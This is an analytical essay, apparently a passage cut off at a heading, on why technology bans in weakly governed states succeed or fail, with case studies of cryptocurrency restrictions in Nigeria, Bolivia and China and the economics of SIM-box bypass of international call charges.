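# Why national technology bans succeed or fail in states with weak enforcement

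## What a technology ban asks of a state, and how to tell whether it worked

A technology ban is a national rule that forbids all or most people from using, selling or servicing a technology. Governments have banned cryptocurrency trading, internet telephone calls, ride-hailing apps, leaded petrol, and virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a person's connection so that the local network can't see which sites they visit. Many of these governments have few inspectors, few technical staff and underpaid police.

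Technology bans in states with weak enforcement have had very different results. By the beginning of 2006 the countries of sub-Saharan Africa had stopped selling leaded petrol, and it did not come back. In February 2021 Nigeria's central bank ordered banks to close the accounts of customers who traded cryptocurrency. Nigerians kept trading, many through peer-to-peer deals, in which two individuals buy and sell directly and usually pay by ordinary bank transfer. The central bank lifted the restriction in December 2023. Officials can test petrol in the tanks of the few refineries and importers that supply a country, but a peer-to-peer trade needs only two people with phones, and the payment looks like any other.

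### Users, sellers and intermediaries

A ban on users makes it an offence to own or use the technology. Police then have to watch everybody, and each successful case removes one user. A ban on sellers applies only to dealers, shops or the companies that run a service. There are fewer sellers than users, and they are easier for police to find because they have to let customers find them.

A state has the least to do when it can order intermediaries to enforce a ban. Intermediaries are firms that people depend on to use the technology, such as banks, network operators, app stores or importers. When most use requires one step that a few intermediaries control, that step is a chokepoint. Nigeria took this approach in 2021 with an order that bound banks but did not make owning cryptocurrency a crime.

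A government can get a lot from intermediaries such as network operators, because a company with masts and an office in the country can obey an order or leave, but cannot easily ignore it. Poetranto (2026) recounts in *The Architecture of Digital Repression* that after the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the junta made network operators install surveillance equipment, hand over user data and enforce SIM card registration. In 2022, two foreign operators, Telenor of Norway and Ooredoo of Qatar, sold their businesses to buyers with links to the military and left the country.

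Fukuyama and Schaake point out in *Digital Technologies in Emerging Countries* that smaller countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America often lack both the market size and the state capacity to influence the big online platforms, whereas China and India have set their own terms.

### The four steps of enforcement

Whoever the target is, somebody has to notice the violation, identify the violator and impose a penalty, and then other people have to learn about it. The last step matters because a ban works mainly by deterring people the police never deal with.

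A technology can make any of these steps difficult. An official may see encrypted connections in a neighbourhood's internet traffic but not know which ones break the rule, or who in a shared house made them. A traffic officer can see a banned motorcycle taxi from across the road but may take a bribe instead of bringing a court case.

The chance that a violation is punished is the chance that officials notice it, multiplied by the chance that they trace a noticed violation to a person or firm, multiplied by the chance that a traced case ends in a penalty. *Deterrence*, by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, treats the certainty of punishment for ordinary crime in the same way, as a series of conditional probabilities such as the chance of arrest and then the chance of conviction given arrest. Suppose officials notice one violation in ten and trace four in ten of those. The detection probability,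 meaning the chance that a given violation is both noticed and traced, is then 4 percent. If half of the traced cases end in a penalty, 2 percent of violations are punished. Courts that penalized every traced case would raise that figure only to 4 percent, while noticing every violation would raise it to 20 percent, so a government that spends its money on the wrong step gains little.

### State capacity, as distinct from harshness

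State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory. The idea goes back to the sociologist Michael Mann, whose paper *The autonomous power of the state* (1984) distinguished two meanings of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out political decisions throughout its territory.

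He illustrates this with a despot he calls the Red Queen, who can have anyone at hand beheaded, though people out of her sight are fairly safe. By contrast, the leaders of a modern democracy cannot execute anyone on a whim, but the state can tax nearly everyone's income at source.

The two kinds of power vary independently, so Mann crossed them to get four ideal types.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
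|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal | Bureaucratic |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial | Authoritarian |

The imperial type, for which his examples are ancient states such as Rome and Persia, is the most relevant here. Its rulers can decree almost anything, but they can coordinate society only with the help of other powerful groups. A present-day government in that position can announce a ban overnight, with ten-year prison sentences, but it will depend on banks, phone companies and local notables to put the ban into effect.

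Capacity is harder to measure than to define. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) provides the measure with perhaps the best coverage. It uses 21 indicators of a state's ability to tax, keep order and administer, including the share of tax revenue from income tax, the frequency of censuses and expert ratings of the bureaucracy. Hanson and Sigman treat each indicator as a noisy measure of one hidden quantity, which they estimate for up to 163 countries a year from 1960 to 2015. Scores run from -2.31 to 2.96, with a mean of 0.26. A low-capacity state, or weakly governed jurisdiction, is one towards the bottom of such a scale.

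The score also predicts how well a state handles routine tasks such as returning mail. An earlier team of economists had posted ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and counted how many came back. Hanson and Sigman found that, at equal income per head, a country one point higher on their scale returned about 21 percentage points more of the letters, and did so about 69 days faster. Returning a letter takes a clerk who turns up and follows a procedure, not coercion, and a ban mostly depends on the same kind of work.

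The number of police officers per head, by contrast, is almost uncorrelated with the score (0.03). Hanson and Sigman suggest that rulers may hire more police because they are weak or embattled, or that training and organisation may matter more than numbers. They also acknowledge that their index may miss something about security forces.

The index has two limits for studying bans. It stops in 2015, before many of the bans on cryptocurrency and apps, and it gives only one number per country, so a country with a low score can still have a competent central bank. Hanson and Sigman looked for separate dimensions of taxing, coercing and administering but could not find them in the data, so a state that is strong in one is usually strong in the others. A ban enforced by a single good agency may be an exception.

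### Why a weak state can shut down the internet but not one app

With a total internet shutdown, the government can skip the hardest of the four steps, noticing a violation and identifying the violator. It orders a few operators to switch off and can check from any phone whether they obeyed.

A selective block needs much more. Officials have to list the addresses the banned service uses and update the list as the service changes them. They also need equipment that can distinguish one kind of traffic from another, and engineers to run it. They have to repeat this work for each tool people adopt to get around the block. China has run a national filtering system since 1998, on networks that state-owned companies largely built and maintain.

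Myanmar's record fits this reasoning. Poetranto reports at least 85 internet shutdowns there in 2024. That May, the campaign group Justice For Myanmar found that the junta had acquired a new system for filtering and monitoring web traffic, so the junta was evidently trying to buy the ability to block selectively, which it lacked. This does not prove the reasoning, because the junta is at war with much of its population and may want whole towns offline for military reasons.

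A state's control over its network infrastructure matters separately from its general capacity. In a chapter of Fukuyama and Schaake's volume, Inga Kristina Trauthig compares three authoritarian governments and finds that state control over infrastructure is strongest in Iran, present in Egypt and barely achieved in Morocco.

Shutdowns stop card payments, businesses and the government's own offices along with the target, so governments keep them short. They suit an election week or a protest much better than a permanent ban.

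### Unable or unwilling

A ban may go unenforced because the state can't enforce it or because it doesn't try. The political scientist Alisha Holland has done the most to distinguish these cases. In *Forbearance* (2016), she argues that politicians often withhold sanctions on purpose, for votes as well as for money.

Holland (2015), in *Voting for Forbearance*, defines forbearance as a government's revocable choice not to enforce a law it has the capacity to enforce. Because the choice is revocable, violators know the police could come tomorrow. The case is ordinary weak enforcement if the government lacks that capacity, and legalisation if it gives up its right to enforce.

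Street vending in Bogotá shows how to tell whether a state is unable to enforce a ban or unwilling to. From 2003 the city's mayors drew their strongest support from poor voters, and police operations against unlicensed vendors fell sharply. Holland's *Why all the illegal street vending* shows that the police budget rose in the same period, so a shortage of money cannot explain the drop. One mayor, Luis Garzón, said he was "not going to tell the police to repress."

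Street vendors in Lima valued a pitch on the central streets at about $1,560 a year, while the city's largest formal welfare programme paid a poor family around $115. In a survey experiment in Bogotá, Holland found that 60 percent of poor respondents thought a candidate who promised not to enforce served their interests, against 25 percent for a candidate who planned to enforce. Politicians have the same incentive not to enforce a technology ban that takes away the living of many poor drivers or traders.

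This suggests checking, for any failed ban, whether enforcement rose when the budget did, and whether the police went where the violations were or where the government's opponents were. Neither check is decisive. Holland writes that enforcement is uniform in states with scant personnel or budgets, so uneven enforcement would point to choice. Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo (2019), in *Understanding Institutional Weakness*, are less sure. They observe that a state that can enforce only some rules some of the time has to choose its targets, and that political calculation always influences the choice. They add that today's incapacity can result from earlier decisions not to invest.

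Their account also covers rules that are weak for reasons that have little to do with policing. A rule can be insignificant, meaning that everyone complies because nobody wanted to do what it forbids. In 2014, for example, Alabama's voters barred the state from adopting foreign laws at odds with citizens' rights. The main target was Islamic law, which Alabama had no prospect of adopting. A rule can also be unstable, with each new government rewriting it to suit its own preferences. Or it can be "window dressing", which officials pass without intending to enforce it. A ban on a technology that has hardly arrived in the country may be insignificant, and one that a government announces to please a foreign lender may be window dressing.

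Brinks and colleagues also treat a state's capacity to enforce a rule as relative to the resistance it meets. The United States was a strong state and spent heavily on Prohibition, but it still did not end drinking. Support from society makes enforcement easier. In Lima, the construction industry's chamber supported enforcement against illegal activity, and officials cracked down. In Bolivia, the miners who broke the rules were allies of the governing party, and officials tolerated the violations. Technology bans often have similar support from a business that the new technology undercuts, such as a telephone company losing revenue to internet calls.

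### When a person complies

The economist Gary Becker supplied the standard way to think about an individual's decision. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Write *Y* for the income from the offence, *f* for the money equivalent of the punishment, *p* for the probability of conviction and *U* for the person's utility function. The expected utility is then

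*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*).

Someone who cares only about average gains and losses complies when the probability of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from violating the ban. The gain is what the violation brings in beyond the best lawful alternative, and the penalty is what a person who gets caught can expect to bear in practice.

A hypothetical shopkeeper earns an extra $50 a month by selling a banned device. As in the earlier example, the chance of detection is 4 percent a month. The fine is $500, but courts impose it in only half of traced cases, so the expected penalty if caught is $250. Four percent of that is $10 a month, which is less than the $50 gain, so the shopkeeper keeps selling.

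The government could raise the fine, but this helps only up to the amount a court can collect. In theory, any fine above $2,500 would deter the shopkeeper, since 4 percent of half of $2,500 is $50. But if the shopkeeper has only $600 in goods and cash that a court could seize, fines of $2,500 and $25,000 have the same expected cost, $12. Holland makes a similar legal point about poor households that steal electricity, which may be "judgment proof", meaning that a court can rule against them and collect nothing. With the loss capped at $600, the government can deter the shopkeeper only by raising detection above roughly 17 percent or making the courts more reliable.

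If detection is close to zero, the size of the fine hardly matters, even for the rich. When one violation in a thousand is detected, doubling the fine from $500 to $1,000 raises the expected cost from 25 cents to 50 cents a month, and the fine would have to pass $100,000 to outweigh a $50 gain. Large fines also make larger bribes worth paying. Prison can deter people who have no money, but it requires courts and cells, which a low-capacity state lacks in sufficient number.

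In the simple formula, a 10 percent rise in detection has the same effect as a 10 percent rise in the penalty. Evidence on crime suggests that detection matters more. Nagin reviews a study of Florida offenders that found no statistically detectable drop in offending when they turned 18 and became subject to the harsher adult courts. Much longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect either. In a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, a short but nearly certain spell in jail did work. Most of this evidence is American and concerns theft, violence and fines, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to people who install a forbidden app. The explanation plausibly still applies, since a longer sentence adds little deterrence for somebody who does not expect to be caught.

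Even certain detection won't deter violations if the penalty is trivial. A French law of 2000 required parties to field equal numbers of male and female candidates or pay a fine. Candidate lists are public, so every violation could be seen, but the larger parties simply paid. Brinks and colleagues quote one party leader as saying, "We prefer to pay fines than lose elections!"

The same condition explains why enforcing a ban through intermediaries is appealing. Suppose a bank earns $200,000 a year from the accounts of cryptocurrency traders, and its licence is worth $50 million to its owners. A 1 percent yearly chance of losing the licence costs the owners an expected $500,000 a year, so they close the accounts. Unlike the shopkeeper, the bank has plenty to lose and little to gain from any one customer.

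### Yardsticks

Brinks and colleagues measure the strength of a rule by the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. They prefer this to the share of its official goal that a rule achieves, because a rule with a modest goal can achieve all of it while changing little. A ban that cuts one technology's users from a million to 600,000 has done more than a ban that cuts another's from 1,000 to none, though only the second reached its goal. The difference is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the ban. Use of a new technology may be rising or falling anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison can overstate or understate the ban's effect. Five measures help, though each misses something.

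**Volume of use**, meaning how many people use the banned technology or how much of it they use, is the most direct measure. It is also the one a ban makes hardest to collect, because users hide and the available figures often come from companies with a commercial interest in them. After a government blocks a popular site, VPN companies often announce a jump in downloads. A rise of 1,000 percent from 500 downloads a day means 5,500 a day, which is few in a country of 40 million. Downloads also don't equal users, since one person may install three free VPNs and delete two, while another may get the file from a friend and not be counted.

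Figures from cryptocurrency trading platforms need to be read just as carefully. They measure the value of trades, not the number of people trading, so $100 traded ten times counts as $1,000. Some traders also trade with themselves to make a market look busy. If the local currency loses half its value against the dollar, volume in local currency doubles even when the dollar value of trading stays the same. Recorded volume also falls when a platform leaves the country or trading moves into private chat groups, even if no one has stopped trading.

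**Price premium** is how much more the banned thing costs inside the country than outside. If a digital coin worth 1,000 units of local currency abroad sells for 1,100 at home, the premium is 10 percent. A high premium suggests that the ban makes supply risky or scarce, though taxes and currency controls can also produce one. A low premium may mean either that the ban is doing little to restrict supply or that people have lost interest. The premium is also a smuggler's gross margin, so a ban that restricts supply increases the reward for smuggling.

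**Displacement** is banned activity that moves to another channel, product or country instead of stopping, as Nigerian cryptocurrency trading moved from exchanges to peer-to-peer deals. If displacement isn't counted, a fall in one channel's volume can look like success. Researchers can easily underestimate it because they find it only where they think to look. Partial displacement can still leave a ban with some effect if the new channel is slower, more expensive or riskier than the old one.

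**Time to repeal** is easy to measure but also easy to misinterpret. An early repeal often means that the ban failed or cost too much, but it can also follow a change of government or the end of the emergency that prompted the ban. A ban's long survival is weak evidence that it worked, because an unenforced ban doesn't bother people enough for them to repeal it.

The last yardstick is whether the ban met its **stated aim**. A government that blocks an app to stop a protest may halve the app's use and still face the protest. This yardstick can mislead, because governments do not always state their real aims. A ban announced as a public safety measure may exist to protect a state telephone company's revenue, and it could protect that revenue without making the public safer.

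## Closing bank accounts: bans on cryptocurrency trading

Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers in many countries keep synchronized. No central bank can shut it down or delete an entry. But most people want to buy and sell coins for local money, and for that they usually need a bank. Central banks supervise banks and can give them orders, so a government that wants to stop cryptocurrency trading often starts with the banks.

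### How the order works

Most people trade through an exchange, a company that matches buyers and sellers of coins. A customer in Lagos sends naira, Nigeria's currency, to the exchange's bank account, and the exchange credits the customer's balance. *Bitcoin Market Segmentation and Regulatory Effect* (Dufouleur, 2026) explains that exchanges record these trades in their own books. A transaction reaches the blockchain only when a customer moves coins to a private wallet or another exchange. Everyday trading therefore depends on exchanges having bank accounts.

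The central bank tells every bank in writing to close the accounts of cryptocurrency exchanges, and the banks obey to protect their licences. The exchanges can then no longer accept deposits or pay out withdrawals in local currency. Their websites still work and customers still own their coins, but customers have no direct way to turn those coins into cash.

Exchanges respond by hosting peer-to-peer trades. A seller advertises coins at a price in naira. When a buyer accepts, the exchange locks the seller's coins, and the buyer sends naira from a personal bank account to the seller's. Once the seller confirms that the money has arrived, the exchange releases the coins to the buyer. The exchange never handles naira, and to the banks the payment looks like any other transfer between two people, such as one for rent or a used phone.

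A bank can still spot and freeze the account of a dealer who receives two hundred transfers a week from strangers, but it has almost no chance of spotting somebody who buys $50 of coins a month. Under the order, the chance of detection is therefore fairly high for exchanges and large dealers and close to zero for everyone else.

### Nigeria

The Nigerian ban brought two regulators into conflict. In September 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission said it would treat digital coins as securities and register them. On 5 February 2021 the central bank reminded all banks that they could not deal in cryptocurrency or process payments for exchanges, and banks closed the accounts they linked to cryptocurrency trading. Templars' *Navigating the Regulatory Headwinds for Crypto Exchanges in Nigeria* (2024), a law firm's client briefing, reports that the commission responded six days later by suspending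 affected firms' applications to its start-up programme until the firms could operate bank accounts. The commission published full licensing rules in May 2022, but most exchanges had no use for a licence without a bank account.

Adamu Lamtek, a deputy governor of Nigeria's central bank, said in March 2021 that the bank had only kept cryptocurrency transactions out of the banking sector and was not discouraging people from trading. Ordinary traders therefore risked having their bank accounts frozen but did not risk prison.

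Within two weeks of the order, exchanges were offering peer-to-peer trading to get around it, as the Nigerian news site TechCabal reported in *Following regulation on crypto exchanges, Bitcoin prices in Nigeria are up 36%*. *Stablecoins in Nigeria*, by the IMF economists Schimmelpfennig and Zhao (2026), also describes a shift to less regulated channels, especially peer-to-peer platforms.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much trade moved. *Regulating the Crypto Market in Nigeria*, an IMF staff paper (De Luna Martinez and Kale 2025), notes that neither the authorities nor the main exchanges publish volumes. Figures from a single peer-to-peer marketplace are a poor substitute, because it gains customers when a ban cuts off the ordinary exchanges, so its volume can rise while total trading falls.

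On 22 December 2023 the central bank let banks open accounts for licensed crypto firms again, though banks still may not hold or trade coins. By then the naira was collapsing. Templars puts the official price of a dollar at about 641 naira in June 2023 and 1,538 in March 2024. Many Nigerians were buying stablecoins, which are coins meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The exchanges showed the price of these coins in naira, in effect publishing a price for the dollar far above the official rate.

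Officials accused the exchanges of fixing the exchange rate. In early 2024 the telecommunications regulator reportedly ordered network operators to block several exchanges' websites. The government also shut down unlicensed platforms. It said about $26 billion had passed through them from sources and users it could not properly identify. It then banned peer-to-peer trading, which had grown partly because of its own 2021 order. These measures have been hard to enforce. De Luna Martinez and Kale report that the securities commission struggles to identify the foreign exchanges that serve Nigerians, that some platforms operate from neighbouring countries, and that traders can use VPNs to avoid detection.

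The best-known estimate of the Nigerian market, from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, is $59 billion for the year from July 2023 to June 2024. IMF staff have described this figure in two ways. Schimmelpfennig and Zhao call it inflows, while De Luna Martinez and Kale call it the volume of transactions in which at least one party was registered in Nigeria. The second description is a much weaker claim because transaction volume counts the same coin each time it changes hands.

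The estimate shows that Nigeria had a very large market after almost three years of restriction. It cannot show that trade grew because the ban ended, since the restriction on banks was in force for nearly half of the year it covers. In the staff paper's breakdown, about 76 percent of trades were for more than $10,000, which suggests that importers and professional dealers were active as well as people with small savings.

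### Reading the price premium

On 17 February 2021, twelve days after the central bank's letter, TechCabal found that Bitcoin cost 36 percent more in Nigeria than elsewhere, at around $71,000 against $51,000 (39 percent more at these rounded prices). The premium was 3.2 percent in South Africa and about 1 percent in Malaysia and Argentina.

Some of the Nigerian gap may reflect the choice of exchange rate rather than the ban. A dollar cost about 380 naira officially and about 480 from street dealers, and TechCabal did not state which rate it used to compare naira and dollar prices. If a coin sold in Nigeria for the world price converted at the street rate, a comparison at the official rate would seem to show a 26 percent premium. If TechCabal used the official rate, the premium at the street rate was only about 8 percent.

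The remaining premium could come from fewer sellers or more buyers, and trading volume helps show which. If the ban had only driven sellers away, the price would have risen and fewer coins would have changed hands. If price and volume rose together, demand must have grown, whatever happened to supply. TechCabal reported growing public interest alongside the premium and concluded that the central bank could do little to reverse it, but the volume data are too sparse to confirm that demand grew. Even if volume rose, the ban could still have slowed the market's growth, because an extra cost of 8 percent would keep some buyers out.

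There is better evidence that orders to banks affect prices. Dufouleur, an economist at the Banque de France, compared Bitcoin prices in 22 currencies since September 2013 with the dates on which crypto rules took effect. The study measured how far the local price was from the dollar price, in either direction. After allowing for inflation, capital controls and fixed differences between countries, Dufouleur found wider gaps where governments had imposed partial bans, most of them aimed at banks. Gaps were narrower where governments had extended securities and payments law to crypto.

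Bans pushed local cryptocurrency prices further from the dollar price, whether they started above or below it. This is what one would expect if a ban stops traders from buying coins where they are cheap and selling them where they are expensive. A restriction can therefore succeed without producing a premium, and on average, countries with more bans had lower local prices.

The sample includes neither Nigeria nor Bolivia. Dufouleur excluded India and Argentina, which had two of the widest gaps, because their price series were too short. In a robustness check, the effects appeared in the long run but not the short run, which is another reason to doubt that the order to banks alone produced a 36 percent premium in twelve days.

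### Bolivia

Bolivia seems to offer the opposite lesson. Its central bank banned Bitcoin and other virtual currencies in 2014, citing consumer protection and financial stability (Marcasur, 2025). On 25 June 2024, the bank allowed people to use electronic payments for cryptocurrency. A year later, it reported $294 million in transactions for January to June 2025, up from $46.5 million in the same months of 2024.

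The Banco Central de Bolivia's *En un año las operaciones en activos virtuales crecieron* (2025) put the growth at more than 630 percent. Central Banking's *Crypto usage in Bolivia skyrockets by more than 500%* corrected this to about 532 percent, because a total that is 6.3 times as large has grown by 5.3 times its original size. The bank's chart has one source, the exchange Binance. The chart, an earlier release, the Banco Central de Bolivia's *En cuatro meses, uso de activos virtuales supera los $us75 millones* (2024), and a Reuters story that WKZO carried together give a rough picture of the pace.

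| Period | Volume | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024, ban in force until 25 June | $46.5 million | $7.8 million |
| July 2024 | $13.7 million | $13.7 million |
| October 2024 | $23.7 million | $23.7 million |
| January to June 2025 | $294 million | $49 million |
| May 2025, a record | $68 million | $68 million |

Bolivians traded $46.5 million on Binance in six months when cryptocurrency was almost entirely illegal, so the ban did not stop trading. Monthly trade nearly doubled in July 2024 from its earlier average, as would be expected if the ban had been holding it down. But trade may already have been rising in the spring, which would not be visible in a six-month total.

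Monthly volume rose by about $6 million from the first half of 2024 to July, and then by another $35 million to the average for early 2025. Some of the later growth could also be due to the repeal, since people may have needed time to hear about it and learn to use an exchange.

The dollar shortage is the main rival explanation. Bolivia has been short of dollars since 2023, according to Los Tiempos' *A falta de dólares, la banca migra a las criptomonedas* (2026), and stablecoins are a substitute for them. Reuters' *Bolivia crypto transactions up over 530% amid currency woes* (2025) linked the growth in trading to the shortage, high inflation and the falling boliviano. LatinNews' *Economic Highlights* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the official rate was still 6.96 bolivianos to the dollar, while the central bank's new reference rate, based on the wholesale market, was 9.32.

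The shortage began more than a year before the repeal, so it cannot by itself explain a jump in July 2024, though it could easily explain why volume kept climbing for the next ten months.

The count may also have begun to include trade it had previously missed. A Bolivian who bought coins for cash through a private chat group in 2023 did not appear in Binance's figures. If the same person moved to Binance in 2024 because paying by bank transfer was now legal, recorded trade rose without any increase in actual trade. Activity inside the banks grew from almost nothing, with 812 operations in July 2024 and 1,719 in October. By the end of May 2025 the financial regulator's count had reached 10,193. Because the central bank had only just opened this channel, those figures are weak evidence of how much trade the ban had suppressed.

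The ban probably reduced trading in Bolivia, perhaps by close to half if the July jump is a fair measure of its effect. The sixfold rise greatly overstates that effect.

### Nepal, Cambodia, Algeria and Pakistan

In September 2021, Nepal's central bank declared cryptocurrency transactions themselves illegal, along with mining, in which people run computers that maintain a currency's ledger in return for new coins. Police have arrested people, including seven in 2017 whom they accused of running Bitcoin exchanges. Yet Nepal ranked 16th globally in Chainalysis's 2022 index of cryptocurrency adoption, which adjusts for income and population. In January 2023, the telecommunications regulator told internet providers to block trading sites.

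In December 2024, Cambodia's telecommunications regulator blocked the websites of 16 exchanges that had no local licence, including Binance and Coinbase, but their phone apps kept working. In the same month, the central bank began to let banks handle certain asset-backed coins with its approval, so the government was steering people towards licensed firms rather than trying to end all use.

In July 2025, Algeria tightened its 2018 ban on cryptocurrency, while Pakistan set up an authority to license crypto firms. Under Algeria's new law, people can be imprisoned for two months to a year for buying, owning or mining cryptocurrency. To enforce it against ordinary users, police would have to find an app on somebody's phone. Pakistan's central bank had ordered banks in 2018 not to process cryptocurrency payments, but four years later the country ranked sixth in the Chainalysis index of cryptocurrency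 adoption.

### Do countries with bans use less cryptocurrency?

The broadest comparison is the Atlantic Council's *Cryptocurrency Regulation Tracker* (2025). Of the 75 countries it covers, 45 allow cryptocurrency, 20 ban some activities and 10 have a general ban. The tracker found only a weak correlation between how restrictive a country is and how much its residents use cryptocurrency, and inferred from this that bans are generally ineffective.

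The correlation does not support so strong a conclusion. The sample includes the G20 members plus the countries with the highest adoption, so a country where a ban had worked well was less likely to be in it. Governments also have the most reason to ban cryptocurrency when they are defending a fixed exchange rate or limiting transfers abroad, which is also when people most want it. *Patterns and Determinants of Global Cryptocurrency Flows* (Friedrich and Zhao, 2026) examined up to 162 countries and found that people use cross-border cryptocurrency flows partly to adjust to bad economic and financial conditions. In a country with such conditions, a ban could cut use by a third and still leave it higher than in a stable neighbour where cryptocurrency is legal.

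Adoption figures can also err in the opposite direction, making bans look more effective than they are. Chainalysis relies heavily on web traffic to locate users, and somebody who reaches an exchange through a VPN can appear to be in another country.

China is the clearest case of a large effect. *Corporate Finance in the Age of Fintech* (2025) describes work by the economists Borri and Shakhnov showing that the yuan's share of world Bitcoin trading volume fell from about 90 percent to less than 10 percent within days, and approached zero by early 2018. Some of the lost volume was probably fake, because the big Chinese exchanges charged no trading fees until January 2017, so traders could trade with themselves for free.

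Some of the remaining trading moved elsewhere. Trading rose by more than 25 percent in Korean won and by 20 percent in Japanese yen, according to *Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* (2022), and Chinese peer-to-peer exchanges grew. China has far more control over its banks and networks than Nigeria does, but it still could not stop people trading with each other. It did close what had been the world's largest open market, and buying coins in China now takes more effort and carries more risk.

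### The case for regulation, and the case for a ban

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, and the IMF both advise most countries to regulate cryptocurrency instead of banning it. In a 2023 paper on emerging economies, the BIS warned that an outright ban "might not prove enforceable" because so much of the market is offshore and its users trade under pseudonyms (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2023). It added that policymakers could "lose all sight of these markets" (quoted in Blockworks, *Crypto bans in emerging economies might be unenforceable*). Nigeria supports the second warning. When its central bank cut exchanges off from the banks, it also lost the records that the exchanges' accounts would have provided.

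A joint paper that year by the IMF and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, similarly argued that blanket bans are expensive and technically demanding to enforce and give people more reason to evade the rules (reported in Business Today, 2023).

Neither institution rules out restrictions. The IMF's directors agreed that strict bans were not the best first option, but that targeted restrictions could suit countries whose authorities have limited capacity (IMF, 2023). A few did not want to exclude outright bans. Nigeria's 2021 order was closer to a targeted restriction than to a blanket ban, and it still drove trade out of the authorities' sight.

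Regulation also takes capacity, because a licensing system needs officials who can find unlicensed firms, read licensed firms' reports and act on what they learn. Nigeria's tax authority, for example, relies on people to report their own gains from cryptocurrency, and De Luna Martinez and Kale note that most users have avoided doing so. Licensing has the practical advantage of giving exchanges a reason to come forward, because a licence gets them a bank account.

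The best argument for a ban is that crypto makes capital flight easier. Many poorer countries limit how much money residents may send abroad and rely on banks to check who is paying whom and why. *Capital Flow Management Measures in the Digital Age* (He, Kokenyne Ivanics and colleagues, 2022) points out that people can hold and trade crypto without any such intermediary. A Nigerian can buy coins with naira and sell them to somebody overseas, who pays dollars into the Nigerian's foreign bank account. No bank has exchanged naira for dollars, and the Nigerian authorities see at most a domestic transfer.

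If a ban adds 8 percent to the price of coins, it works like an 8 percent tax on using them to move savings out of the country, which could slow an outflow during a crisis. But the premium also rewards people who bring coins in. A Nigerian working in London gets 8 percent more naira by sending stablecoins home than by sending dollars at the street rate, so the banks lose dollars they might have received. Whether the country gains overall depends on which response is larger, and no one has measured either. Nigerian officials believed that crypto trading had helped to weaken the naira, but De Luna Martinez and Kale found the data too poor to establish how much.

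The case for keeping banks themselves out of cryptocurrency is much stronger. If a bank holds no coins and accepts none as collateral, a crash in their price cannot directly wipe out its capital. Supervisors already inspect banks' balance sheets, so enforcing this rule adds little work for a low-capacity state. Nigeria kept this rule when it lifted the rest of the restriction in 2023.

None of these rules removes the reason people want dollar stablecoins. Schimmelpfennig and Zhao argue that the best defence is a stable and credible currency. Bolivia has begun to test part of that remedy. In June 2026 it abandoned the exchange rate it had fixed since 2011 (Erbol, *BCB determinará el Tipo de Cambio cada día hábil*, 2026), and it now sets the official rate each working day from the prices banks pay customers for dollars. A month later banks were still short of dollars and were offering customers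 USDT, a dollar stablecoin, according to Los Tiempos. By September the government was preparing to supervise cryptocurrency to limit improper outflows of capital (eju.tv, *El Gobierno anuncia “marco regulatorio” para activos virtuales*, 2026). If trading falls once dollars are easy to buy at the official rate, that will be good evidence that the dollar shortage, more than the repeal, caused the boom.

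## Price gaps that pay for evasion: bans on internet telephony

When someone in London phones a mobile in Dhaka, the British phone company pays a Bangladeshi one a termination charge to carry the last leg of the call. Many poorer countries set this charge far above the cost of carrying the call and divided the proceeds between the treasury and the phone companies, some of them state-owned. VoIP (voice over internet protocol) carries calls as internet data and can avoid the charge, so governments banned it or reserved it for licensed companies.

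As with the official price of the dollar in Nigeria and Bolivia, a government had fixed a price that people could make money by avoiding. The charge was easy to collect because a few operators handled all the legal calls. Emigrants calling home paid much of it through their phone bills, although foreigners seemed to be paying it.

### What a SIM box earns

The usual tool for avoiding the charge is a SIM box, which holds many SIM cards, the chips that identify a phone to its network. *Bypass Fraud Detection* (2017) describes how this works. Normally, a transit carrier, which passes calls between countries, hands a call to a phone company in the destination country and pays the termination charge. In a bypass, the carrier sends the call over the internet to a SIM box there, which dials the recipient from one of its cards and connects the two calls. The phone company sees a call between two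 local customers and charges the local price.

The cards can be in a different building from the radio equipment. *SigN* (2025), a paper on detecting the boxes, describes systems in which a separate rack of cards connects to the radios over the internet, while the network records only where the radios are. Police who raid that address may find only the radios.

*The Effects of SIM Box Fraud on QoS*, which Amadou Sowe presented at an International Telecommunication Union workshop, gives figures for the Gambia that show how profitable this can be. The termination charge was $0.45 a minute and a local call cost $0.069, a gap of $0.381. The table assumes that the equipment costs $10,000 and that a box holds 32 cards, each carrying five hours of calls a day for 20 days a month. The last column shows the results if the Gambia cut its termination charge to $0.10.

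| | Charge of 45 cents | Charge of 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin per minute | $0.381 | $0.031 |
| Gross margin per card per month | $2,286 | $186 |
| Gross margin per box per month | $73,152 | $5,952 |
| Time to earn back the equipment | 4 days | 50 days |
| Fine that cancels the margin, at 4 percent detection a month | $1.8 million | $139,000 |

The last row applies Becker's condition that, to deter operators, the fine plus the lost equipment, multiplied by the chance of detection, has to match the monthly margin. A court is unlikely to collect a $1.8 million fine from someone who rents a flat and owns a rack of radios. Without any fine, police would have to seize the average box within four days of its first call to deter operators. Blocking cards is even less effective, since a $2 card earns back its price in just over five minutes.

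The box's owner does not keep the whole margin, because the transit carrier wants a discount for taking the risk. If the owner keeps half, the fine still has to be about $900,000. Some industry estimates are higher. Modern Ghana reported an estimate by the anti-fraud company Revector of up to $3,000 in lost revenue per card per month, at 10 cents a minute. That would take 30,000 minutes, or nearly 21 days of nonstop talk, so it is an extreme case.

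The Gambia also lacked much of what enforcement requires. According to Sowe, it had no national identity cards, no way to check identities when people registered SIM cards and no tools for tracking incoming international calls. Officials would have struggled to notice violations or identify the violators. Among other measures, Sowe recommended cutting the charge drastically.

### Bangladesh

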